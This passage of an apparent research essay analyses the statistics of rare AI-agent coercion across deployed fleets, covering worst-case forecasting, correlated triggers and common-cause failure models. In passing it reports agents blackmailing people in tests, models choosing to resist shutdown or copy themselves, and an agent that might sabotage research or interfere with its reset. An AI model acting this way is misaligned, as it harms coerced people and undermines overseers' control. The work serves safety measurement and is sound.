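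The blackmail test may be the best place to try these methods on coercion, because the model receives one fixed prompt and can make the threat in a single message. 100 clean samples of that prompt are still consistent with a rate of up to 3%, or 0.3 affected runs a day in the three-factor example. If one of the methods showed that the true rate was one in 10,000, the expected number would fall to one affected run every 1,000 days. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 clean samples of the same prompt to support that claim.

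## Unequal risk across runs and forecasts of the worst cases

The formula for the probability of at least one case of coercion, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, uses the same chance of coercion, *p*, for every run. In practice the chance varies, and an inbox containing a secret is more dangerous than one full of invoices. If the runs are independent, these differences barely change the total risk, but they make it much harder to measure because most of it may come from inputs that a test never includes.

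### When each run draws its own risk

In the earlier email example, one inbox in 100,000 is dangerous, with a one in ten chance of a threat, and the rest are safe. If each run gets its inbox independently at random, then every run has the same one in a million chance of coercion before the assistant opens the inbox, which is the average over all inboxes.

The runs are independent, so the chance of a day without coercion is (1 − *p̄*)ᴺ, where *p̄* is the average risk, just as if every run had exactly that risk. For the fleet's 10 million runs, this chance is about one in 22,000. The formula holds for any spread of risks, as long as each run's risk is drawn independently from the same distribution.

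### When the mix of risks is fixed

The result changes slightly if the number of dangerous runs is the same every day. Suppose the same 100 customers have dangerous inboxes and each starts one run a day. The average risk is still one in a million, but the chance of a clean day is now 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000.

Two runs are enough to show why. If their risks are *m* + *d* and *m* − *d*, the chance that both are clean is

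(1 − *m* − *d*)(1 − *m* + *d*) = (1 − *m*)² − *d*²

So any difference between the two risks makes a clean pair less likely, even though the average stays at *m*.

For *N* runs with fixed risks *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that all are clean is the product of the terms 1 − *p*ᵢ, and its logarithm is the sum of the terms log(1 − *p*ᵢ). The function log(1 − *x*) is concave, which means that its graph bends downwards and never rises above any of its tangent lines. The tangent at the average risk gives

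log(1 − *p*ᵢ) ≤ log(1 − *p̄*) − (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)/(1 − *p̄*)

Adding this up over all the runs removes the last term, because deviations from an average sum to zero:

∑ log(1 − *p*ᵢ) ≤ *N* log(1 − *p̄*)

The chance of a period with no coercion is therefore at most (1 − *p̄*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one case is at least 1 − (1 − *p̄*)ᴺ. These bounds are exact only if every run has the same risk.

The most extreme mix puts all the risk into a few runs that are certain to go wrong:

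| | 10 million runs at one in a million each | 10 certain cases among 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected affected runs a day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one | 99.995% | 100% |
| Chance of exactly ten | 12.5% | 100% |
| Chance of 20 or more | 0.3% | 0% |

A fixed, uneven mix of risk across runs makes the daily count vary less and makes days with no coercion rarer. Here, the probability of at least one case rises only slightly because it was already close to 100%. With an expected count of one, concentrating all the risk in a single run would raise that probability from 63% to 100%. With an expected count of 0.1, it would rise only from 9.5% to 10%, because the probability can never exceed the expected count.

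This comparison holds the average per-run rate fixed. The earlier result, that fewer runs are affected when each bad run contains more acts, held the total number of acts fixed, so the two results are consistent. The comparison doesn't apply when all runs share a single uncertain rate, because the runs are then no longer independent.

A real fleet is probably somewhere between the two cases, with some inboxes that return every day and others that appear once. The choice between the cases hardly affects the probability of at least one instance of coercion. An analyst who knows the true average risk per run can use the simple formula for independent runs without overstating that probability.

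### Small changes in the input

Finding the true average is harder because rewording a request can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues tried 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For the request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording. Even if the other 24 rewordings never produced harm, the average over all 26 versions would be about 1%, so a tester who used only the original would underestimate it by a factor of about 80,000.

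The same work gives a formula for the worst case. If a share *F* of inputs has an elicitation probability of at most *τ*, the chance that *n* inputs include at least one above *τ* is 1 − *F*ⁿ. For example, if one input in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10%, a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one. Angell and colleagues reliably predicted the worst cases among 70% of their reworded requests using the other 30%.

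Simple counting fails when no tested input exceeds *τ*, because the measured *F* is then 1 and the formula gives a chance of zero for a deployment of any size. A tester has to extrapolate to estimate the risk from inputs worse than any in the test.

### Extending a line from the ten riskiest inputs

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the inputs that came closest to causing the behaviour, even if none of them did so in an ordinary test. The quantity they forecast is *Q*(*n*), the elicitation probability that the top 1/*n* of inputs reach or exceed. *Q*(1,000) is the threshold for the riskiest one in 1,000. Their method has five steps:

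1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test input.
2. Convert it into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms.
3. Rank the scores and assign each one a rarity. The highest of 1,000 scores stands for roughly the top one in 1,000 inputs, and the tenth highest for the top one in 100.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of the rarity on the other axis.
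5. Extend the line to the size of the deployment and convert the score back into a probability.

If the fitted line is log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*, the score for the top 1/*n* of inputs is *ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Since *a* is negative, the score rises with *n*. Converting the score back to a probability gives *Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)), which stays below 1 however far the line is extended.

The effect is easier to see in powers of ten. If *Q*(*n*) is 10⁻ˣ, each tenfold increase in *n* divides *x* by the same number. Suppose, for illustration, that a test of 1,000 inboxes puts *Q*(100) at 10⁻⁶ and *Q*(1,000) at 10⁻⁴. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so each further step divides it by 1.5:

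| Share of inputs | Chance of coercion that they reach or exceed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |
| 1 in 10 million | 16% | Forecast |

An agent that would probably make no threats during the whole test would therefore receive, on average, one input a day with at least a 16% chance of triggering a threat.

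Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the rarity is nearly a straight line for high enough scores. Jones and colleagues chose this family partly by analogy with training. The logarithm of a language model's prediction error tends to fall steadily as the logarithm of the training effort rises, and searching more inputs for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. These arguments motivate the straight line but don't prove it, so the method depends on how well the line fits real data.

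### Three kinds of forecast

The line can answer three different questions, and the illustrative inboxes give very different-looking answers to them:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among *n* inputs. For a day's 10 million runs, the forecast is *Q*(10 million), or 16%.

- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the line gives about one input in 2.4 billion, so the fleet would meet one every 240 days or so.

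- **Aggregate risk** is the at-least-one probability for *n* inputs when the model answers each one once. Here it is almost 100%.

Worst-query risk and behaviour frequency can both make this fleet look safer than it is. The riskiest 1% of inputs would produce about 13 affected runs a day, but a single input with a 16% chance of coercion adds only 0.16 to that total. About 12 of the 13 would come from the riskiest one in 1,000 inputs, and the test would contain only about one of these. Most of the harm comes from many inputs that are each unlikely to cause it.

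### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, they had a version of Claude trained only to be helpful write 100,000 requests for information. They measured the chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They then used the results from small sets of requests to forecast those for larger sets.

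Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% in the main worst-query results, which cover tests of various sizes and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends heavily on ordinary inputs. The baseline underestimated the worst-query risk in 72% of cases, against 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The typical errors, converted from logarithms into factors, were:

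| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, misuse | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency, misuse | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, misuse | 19 | 330 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 11 | 12,500 |

The straight-line method did better than the baseline every time, but its typical error, a factor of 47, is still large. That error also seems hard to reconcile with 72% of forecasts being within a factor of ten, because if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the method's typical worst-query error almost fivefold but hardly improved the baseline.

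One harmful sentence is also a poor stand-in for all harmful replies. Jones and colleagues used one because they could compute a model's probability of writing it in a single calculation. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead sampled each query at least 100 times and counted a reply as harmful if it contained a telling keyword. Their forecasts for the worst query were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, for deployments of up to 10,000 queries. That is encouraging for forecasting coercion, since threats can take too many forms for one sentence to represent.

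### The test on misaligned choices

A separate experiment by Jones and colleagues is closer to coercion because nobody was trying to make the model misbehave. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions, each with one misaligned option. The questions were about the model seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying itself or important information elsewhere. One was whether it would resist a temporary shutdown needed for an update.

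The worst-query forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no tested prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. In those cases, the forecasts were off by 14 points and the baseline by 18. The two methods were about equally accurate when the researchers combined answers across random sets of ten questions.

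The questions were few and artificial, and Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations. A model that chooses to resist a shutdown in a multiple-choice question might never threaten an executive to prevent one. The experiment supports forecasting how a tendency varies across system prompts, but it doesn't measure the tendency to coerce.

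All of these deployments were also simulated, and none was more than 1,000 times larger than its test. Forecasting a day of the fleet's runs from a test of 1,000 inboxes means extrapolating to 10,000 times the size of the test, and forecasting a year's runs means extrapolating to 3.65 million times its size.

### Why the line tends to be too high

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse the sources of the method's errors and find that it overestimates on average even when the scores follow a perfectly straight line.

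One cause is the rarity the method assigns to each score. In a test of 1,000 inputs, it treats the highest score as a one-in-1,001 event. The true rarity varies from test to test, and its average on the logarithmic scale used for the fit is about one in 1,780. For the tenth-highest score, the method assumes one in 100, and the average is one in 105. The method therefore misplaces the top score much more than the tenth, which makes the line too steep. Fitting rarity to score and then solving for the score, instead of fitting score to rarity directly, makes the line even steeper.

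A forecast based on ten scores is too high on average. If the deployment is 100 times larger than the test, the average forecast equals the expected worst score for a deployment with 4.6 times as many inputs. In the illustration, a worst-query risk of 1.7% for 100,000 inputs would be forecast as about 4.4%. Schwarzer and Niekum derive adjustments that remove this bias exactly, but the forecast remains noisy because it depends on only ten inputs.

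A moderate overestimate is tolerable in a safety forecast, but it can't be relied on as a safety margin, because the forecast is too high if the worst scores rise more slowly than the line and too low if they rise faster.

### When the test misses a dangerous group

A much larger underestimate can occur when a rare kind of input is absent from the test but present in deployment. The line then describes only the ordinary inputs. If the dangerous group makes up a share *ε* of all inputs, the chance that a test of *m* inputs misses it and a deployment of *N* inputs includes it is

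(1 − *ε*)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − *ε*)ᴺ]

The dangerous inboxes make up a fraction *ε* of all inboxes, here one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 inboxes has a 99% chance of including no dangerous ones, while agents in the fleet encounter about 100 of them a day.

Suppose the ordinary inboxes do have some tiny risk, with *Q*(100) at 10⁻¹² and *Q*(1,000) at 10⁻¹¹. Even if the line fit the ten scores perfectly, it would put the worst-query risk for 10 million runs at about one in 60 million. The true figure is 10%, about six million times higher, and the fleet would have ten affected runs a day.

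A few dangerous inboxes in the test would not fix this. A test of 100,000 inboxes would contain one dangerous inbox on average, and the forecast would vary widely depending on whether the test had none, one or two. The test would need well over a million inboxes for the ten highest scores to come reliably from the dangerous group.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real prompts, using messages to ChatGPT that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all 11 models, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. This doesn't prove that a missing group was responsible, because scores that rise faster than the line could produce the same result.

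They also built an experiment in which the test prompts usually missed a rare group. A small model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it. Test sets of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while deployments of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The typical error was a factor of nearly 60. The typical error rose to a factor of about 5,000 when the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others. Jones and colleagues had not studied such a mismatch, since their test and deployment queries came from the same source.

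A better forecasting formula may not help. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no method that sees only common inputs can predict a model's scores on rare ones if the common scores carry little information about them. They propose retraining the model so that its riskiest inputs follow the line more closely. In the password test, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. But the training sets were large enough to include the rare attacks, so a developer would first have to find or invent the dangerous inputs. Training against a risk score can also make it a worse measure of risk, for example if the model learns to leak the password later in its reply. The researchers checked for this by sampling longer replies and found no leaks.

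### Forecasting coercion

Coercion may be especially prone to this problem. No model in the 2025 tests blackmailed anyone without a motive. If real agents behave similarly, nearly all the risk could come from a small group of inputs that are quite unlike the rest. A line fitted to the riskiest of 1,000 everyday inboxes might then reflect how the agent words awkward emails and be no help in predicting blackmail.

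A tester could instead make a separate forecast for the dangerous group. In the three-factor example, ten runs a day, or 3,650 a year, contain both a conflict and leverage. If the tester built 1,000 varied inboxes of that kind, forecasting the year's worst case would mean extrapolating by a factor of 3.65 instead of 3.65 million. This would be much safer, though the total would still depend on the estimate of how often such inboxes occur.

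The forecast also needs at least ten inputs with a measurable chance of coercion. An input that produces no threats in any sample has an estimated probability of zero, so its score is minus infinity. Jones and colleagues had this problem when they sampled replies directly, so they increased the samples per query from 100 to 500 if fewer than ten queries on a topic had produced harm. Even 500 might be far too few for an agent that never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test. Measuring chances of around one in 10,000 in each of 1,000 inboxes would take at least 10 million ordinary runs, as many as the fleet does in a day, although sampling shortcuts for single inputs could reduce the number.

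Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, which would replace some of the invented inboxes with real ones. The fleet completes 300,000 runs in about 43 minutes, and a random sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one inbox from a group that makes up one in 100,000. The operator would still have to measure the chance of coercion for each sampled run, or recognise the dangerous runs by some other sign. Looking only for compromising emails would miss cases like Scott Shambaugh's.

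## How shared triggers change the total

A faulty update can reach every agent in a fleet on the same day, and a fraudulent email can land in thousands of inboxes within an hour. Shared triggers like these change the chance of coercion in many runs at once, so the runs are no longer independent. The effect on the total depends on where the rate came from. If the average rate already includes trigger days, multiplying it by the number of runs still gives the correct expected number of affected runs, but days without coercion are more common, and very bad days far more likely, than if the runs were independent. If the rate comes from a calm period, multiplication also underestimates the expected number.

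### One rate for the whole fleet

In the simplest model, all runs on a given day have the same chance of coercion, *P*, which varies from day to day around an average of *p*. Given *P*, the day's runs are independent. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) applies this model to borrowers who may default together, and calls it an exchangeable Bernoulli mixture.

The expected count is still *Np*, because linearity of expectation doesn't require independence.

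The at-least-one probability can only fall. The chance of a clean day is the average of (1 − *P*)ᴺ over all days, written E[(1 − *P*)ᴺ]. The function (1 − *x*)ᴺ is convex, which means that its graph bends upwards, and the average of a convex function is never less than its value at the average:

E[(1 − *P*)ᴺ] ≥ (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose the expected number of affected runs is zero on half of all days and 20 on the other half. The average is still ten, but 50% of days are clean, compared with one in 22,000 when every day has the same rate. When runs were independent, unequal risks made clean days rarer, because each day included both dangerous and safe runs.

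The probability of at least one case falls sharply only if some days are almost free of risk. If the expected daily count alternates between five and 15, the probability drops only from 99.995% to 99.7%.

The daily count also varies more. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is

Var = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

where the correlation *ρ* is the variance of *P* divided by *p*(1 − *p*). Without correlation, the variance is just *Np*(1 − *p*). The factor in square brackets is the design effect from the discussion of clean tests, with days in place of scenarios. Because it multiplies *ρ* by the number of runs, a correlation that would be negligible in a small test can dominate a fleet. The table shows the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, for the running example's 10 million daily runs:

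| Correlation (*ρ*) | Expected affected runs a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 316 |
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 |

### A trigger on one day in 1,000

Now suppose the fleet never coerces anyone on ordinary days, but on one day in 1,000 a trigger raises the rate of coercion to one in 1,000 runs. The average rate is still one in a million.

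| | Independent runs | Trigger on one day in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected affected runs a day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one in a day | 99.995% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a year without coercion | practically zero | 69% |
| Chance of 100 or more in a day | below 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.1% |

A trigger day brings about 10,000 affected runs, give or take 100. An operator who saw only a typical year would think the fleet was perfectly safe. A response team that prepared for ten cases a day would be idle for years and then get about a thousand times as many cases as it could handle.

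*Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) uses a formula for loan defaults that also applies here. It gives the chance that two particular runs both contain coercion as *ρp*(1 − *p*) + *p*². Dividing by *p* gives the chance that one run contains coercion if another on the same day does. With the correlation of about 0.001 in this example, that chance is about one in 1,000. This is 1,000 times the usual rate, and it applies to each of the other 10 million or so runs.

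Triggers may also last more than a day. If they last ten days and start on one day in 10,000, the share of trigger days and the average count are the same as before. But the chance of a clean year rises to 96%, and each trigger causes about 100,000 cases.

### When the average itself rises

Holding the average at one in a million means that any risk on trigger days has to come off the other days. Real triggers don't work that way, since a fraudulent email on Tuesday does not make agents safer on Wednesday. If an analyst measures the rate in calm conditions, the trigger comes on top of it. With a calm rate of *p*₀ and a rate of *p*₁ on a share *q* of days, the average is

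*p* = (1 − *q*)*p*₀ + *qp*₁

Suppose the fleet's rate of coercion is normally one in a million, but a shared trigger raises it to one in 1,000 on one day in 1,000. The expected number of cases, averaged over all days, is then about 20 a day instead of ten. The trigger multiplies the rate by 1,000 on a thousandth of all days, so those days add about as many cases as all the other days combined.

The underestimate is worse when the calm rate is lower. At a calm rate of one in 100 million, an analyst would predict one affected run every ten days, but the true average would be 10.1 a day. The chance of at least one case on any given day would rise only from 9.5% to 9.6%, because nearly all the cases the analyst misses would fall on a few bad days with many cases each.

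A long trial may not reveal the problem. In the example where coercion happens only on trigger days, a 30-day trial has a 97% chance of showing no coercion. Such a trial would include 300 million runs, so the rule of three would give an upper limit of one in 100 million, a hundredth of the true average rate. The number of runs is misleading because the trial sampled only 30 days, just as it is when many samples come from few scenarios. A trial would have to last about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, to have a 95% chance of including a trigger day.

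Testers could save time by creating the trigger themselves and measuring *p*₁ directly. They would still have to estimate *q*, and they can only create triggers they have thought of.

### A real event or an unknown rate

Runs can also be correlated from an analyst's point of view when no event connects them. Suppose a fleet's rate never changes, but the analyst thinks it is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The fleet will have either about 20 affected runs every day or none. The analyst's expected count for tomorrow is ten, and the probability of at least one affected run is 50%.

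These are the same figures as for the fleet whose expected count was zero on half of all days and 20 on the other half. The two situations differ once the analyst looks beyond the first day:

| | Constant but unknown rate | New rate drawn at random each day |
|---|---|---|
| Expected affected runs tomorrow | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one tomorrow | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a clean year | 50% | about 1 in 10¹¹⁰ |
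| Chance of coercion on the second day, if the first was clean | about 1 in 500 million | 50% |

If the rate is constant but unknown, data can reveal it. One day with no reported coercion is enough here, provided that somebody would have noticed any that occurred. If the rate changes from day to day, more data can show how often it changes but can't make tomorrow's count less variable.

Analysts are usually uncertain about the rate of a rare behaviour by more than a factor of two. Suppose an analyst thinks the per-run rate is equally likely to be one in 10,000, one in 100,000, one in a million, one in 10 million or one in 100 million. The middle rate gives ten affected runs a day, but the average over all five rates is 222, of which the highest rate contributes 200. The probability of at least one affected run in a day is 75%, compared with 99.995% for an analyst who treats the middle rate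 as certain. After a day with no affected runs, the expected daily count falls from 222 to 0.36, because the three highest rates have become very unlikely.

Safety engineers make the same distinction. *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* separates "objective" dependence between events from "state-of-knowledge" dependence between estimates of their probabilities. In its example system of six basic events, both kinds significantly affected the estimated chance of failure, but objective dependence, where present, was likely to overwhelm the other kind. State-of-knowledge dependence may well matter more for coercion, since nobody knows the rate of coercion even to within a factor of ten.

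The two kinds of dependence can also occur together. An operator may know that bad updates happen but not how often, or how much they raise the rate of coercion. From a month without coercion, the operator can then learn a lot about the rate on ordinary days but very little about the rate after a bad update.

### Harms that need several acts

Some harms happen only when many acts of coercion occur together. One threatened official might report the threat, for example, but 100 threatened officials might swing a vote. The expected number of acts is a poor guide to the risk of such harms, because that risk also depends heavily on how correlated the acts are.

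*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses *Z* for the smallest number of individually bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking data. To keep the agent's share of bad actions below a limit *ε*, the developer trains it through debate, in which two AI systems argue and a judge rewards the winner. The safety case must show that the agent is very unlikely to take *Z* bad actions in one working period, such as 12 hours. That calculation depends on *ε*, on the number of actions and on the delay before further training corrects the agent. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, because nobody can tell in advance which errors the training will miss.

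The same calculation for the fleet gives very different results with and without the trigger. In the table, the harm occurs if at least *Z* runs contain coercion on the same day:

| Affected runs needed (*Z*) | Independent runs | Trigger on one day in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 54% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 1 in 4 million | 0.1% |
| 100 | below 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.1% |

The independent fleet is more likely to cause the harm if it takes 21 or fewer threats. Above that, the fleet with the trigger is more likely to cause it, and the gap soon becomes very large. A developer who assumed independence would conclude that a harm needing 100 threats was impossible, when it would happen about once every three years.

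Independence within each day isn't enough if acts on different days add up. The fleet of independent runs makes its hundredth threat after about ten days. Buhl and colleagues therefore require each working period to be isolated from the others, and propose resetting the agent and its data centre between periods. They acknowledge that the agent could interfere with the reset. Copies of the agent might also coordinate without communicating because they are the same model, which a reset would not change.

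Buhl and colleagues note that the argument also fails where a few errors are enough to cause harm. This is often true of coercion, because even a single threat may be unacceptable to the person who receives it.

Correlation can matter even when the threshold is only two coercive runs. Suppose a company requires two officers to approve a payment, and a fraudulent payment goes through only if agents coerce both. If the two runs are independent, the chance of this is one in a million squared, or 10⁻¹². With the trigger it is 10⁻⁹, because a trigger day raises the risk for both runs at once. If the fleet's 10 million daily runs formed 5 million such pairs, agents would coerce both officers in a pair about once in 550 years with independent runs. With the trigger, this would happen to five pairs on each trigger day, or 0.005 pairs a day on average. Both fleets have the same expected number of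 coercive runs, but the expected number of coerced pairs is 1,000 times higher with the trigger.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) make the general point in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that when failures in a system of several AI agents are positively dependent, the chance that the agents fail together is higher than the product of their separate chances of failure. Designers who multiply those chances will therefore overestimate the reliability of safeguards that fail only if several agents fail together.

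### Models from reliability engineering

Nuclear engineers call this problem *common-cause failure*. A plant may have four backup pumps so that it can survive the loss of three, but one batch of contaminated oil could disable them all. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) states that such failures have been recognised as a dominant source of unreliability in systems with backups since the Reactor Safety Study, a 1970s US assessment of nuclear accidents.

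The engineers' simplest model, the *beta-factor model*, divides a component's failure rate into failures of that component alone and events that disable the whole group. The beta factor is the share from group events. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) reports that the model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, and that the beta factor is typically 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment.

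In the *binomial failure rate model*, a shared shock gives each working component the same independent chance of failing, so the shock may disable two of four pumps. The trigger example has this form, since the shock arrives on one day in 1,000 and each run then has a one in 1,000 chance of containing coercion.

A beta-factor version of the fleet can have the same average and the same correlation. Suppose that on one day in a billion every run contains coercion, and that on all other days the runs are independent, with a rate just under one in a million:

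| | Binomial failure rate model | Beta-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected affected runs a day | 10 | 10 |
| Correlation | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Chance of at least one in a day | 0.1% | 99.995% |
| Chance of 100 or more in a day | 0.1% | 1 in 1 billion |
| Affected runs on a shock day | about 10,000 | 10 million |

Two fleets can have the same average and correlation but very different patterns of coercion. One nearly always has no cases but has a disaster every few years, while the other has about ten cases a day and a total disaster once in 2.7 million years.

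Lagos and Ávila found the same problem on a smaller scale. They gave six models the same dependence between any two components and compared the average number of components, out of 30, that failed at the first failure. Across the models, this average ranged from 1.05 to 1.91 with a beta factor of 5%, and from 1.94 to 15 with a beta factor of 50%. The models matched for pairs but diverged as the groups grew, so they could differ even more for a fleet of 10 million runs.

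Fontana and colleagues show that if an analyst knows only the average number of affected runs, any distribution with that average is possible. A fleet that averages ten affected runs a day could have exactly ten every day, or 10 million on one day in a million and none on the rest. The probability of at least one affected run on a given day could therefore be anything from one in a million to 100%. Knowing the correlation as well narrows the range of possible distributions but does not reduce it to one.

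*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026), a theoretical paper, uses a single correlation, *ρ*, to model groups of AI agents that vote on an answer. With probability *ρ* all the agents are right or wrong together, and otherwise their errors are independent. Applied to the fleet with a *ρ* of 0.001, this model gives an at-least-one probability of 99.9%, close to the beta-factor result and about 1,000 times the figure for the trigger example. Liu, Kong and Pei say they don't intend one number to capture every kind of dependence. Their model may be adequate for a vote among a few agents, but it is risky for estimating the worst day of a large fleet.

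### The limits of fitting a model

More detailed models need data on joint failures, which are rare by design. The *alpha-factor model*, for example, uses the shares of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. Engineers usually have much better estimates of a component's total failure rate than of these shares.

Troffaes and colleagues illustrate this with a system of four components and 36 recorded failures. One component failed in 35 of these, and two failed together in the remaining one. None of the records showed three or four components failing together, so the estimates for those events depended mostly on the analyst's starting assumptions. The estimated share of failures involving all four components was 0.1% under one reasonable assumption and 2.5% under another. They call the variation "somewhat alarming" and recommend reporting a range of estimates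 based on a range of starting assumptions.

Data on common-cause failures become even scarcer as safety improves. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 164 common-cause events at US commercial nuclear plants from 1997 to 2001, but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. The number of complete common-cause failures fell from 25 to two. Ma, Zhang and colleagues expect estimation to become harder and possibly require a new method.

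Combining data from different sources helps only if the sources are alike. Ma and colleagues found that the starting estimates for failures with environmental causes, such as fire or debris, were two to three times the general estimates, while those for faults inside a component were about half. For particular kinds of equipment, the final environmental estimates were up to 16 times the general ones. An operator of AI agents could make a similar mistake by using data on past software updates to predict the effects of a fraudulent email campaign.

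The choice of model can also lead analysts to underestimate risk. Kelly and Hemphill compared several estimation methods on simulated data as sparse as real plant records. For extremely small common-cause probabilities, methods based on the binomial failure rate model had the best worst-case performance, but they could underestimate the true probability when failures did not follow that model.

More data won't necessarily correct such an error. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a lower limit on reliability calculated from a fitted model of dependence can become less trustworthy as the sample grows. Sampling error shrinks with more data, but the error from choosing the wrong model stays the same size, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. In the fleet with the trigger, an analyst could estimate the average and the correlation perfectly, fit the beta-factor model and report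 a 99.995% chance of coercion each day when the true chance is 0.1%.

Assuming nothing about dependence avoids this error but often gives a useless answer. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, the guaranteed chance that all four succeed is zero, because their failures might never overlap. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead measure how often particular combinations of agents succeed or fail together, then find the lowest reliability consistent with those measurements. In data from a four-stage system, measuring 14 quantities instead of ten raised the guaranteed reliability from 25% to 41%. A fleet operator could likewise record how many runs go wrong on the same day instead of assuming a particular model. For coercion, the operator would need a record of days on which several agents made threats, and each such day would count as a single observation however many threats it contained.

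## Evidence on whether AI agents fail together

A fleet may consist largely of copies of one model. These copies are much more likely to fail together when they also share an input, an instruction or an event. Sharing a model does not by itself make runs dependent, because the software makes new random draws in every run and two runs on unrelated tasks may have nothing else in common.

The email example, in which one inbox in 100,000 carries a one in ten chance of a threat, shows the difference:

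| | Two copies read unrelated inboxes | Two copies read the same inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both make a threat | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that the second makes a threat if the first does | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 |

Different customers may receive the same fraudulent email, even though the rest of their inboxes usually differ. If all their agents run on the same model, an email that provokes one agent into coercion is likely to provoke others.

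### Two agents on the same task

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this kind of joint failure in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. Their main experiment had 18,000 missions, short retail and finance jobs such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a watchlist. In each mission, one agent handed its work to a second. Ordinary code checked whether each agent had broken any firm rule of its job, so an AI judge could not make the failures look more connected than they were.

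The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, a mid-sized model with 24 billion parameters. The second ran on another copy of Mistral Small, on Ministral 8B (a smaller model from the same company) or on Google's Gemma 3 12B, with 6,000 missions for each:

| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both would fail if independent | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
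| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Different model, different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

Both copies failed in more than one in three missions. If their failures were independent, both would have failed in about one in seven. The second copy failed 92% of the time when the first failed, but only 1.4% of the time when the first succeeded.

The handoff could cause part of this overlap, because a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also tried two layouts in which the agents received the mission separately and never saw each other's work. In one, two copies of Mistral Small both failed on 83% to 85% of the missions where at least one did, compared with 90% in the handoff. Most of the overlap can thus arise without any contact between the agents.

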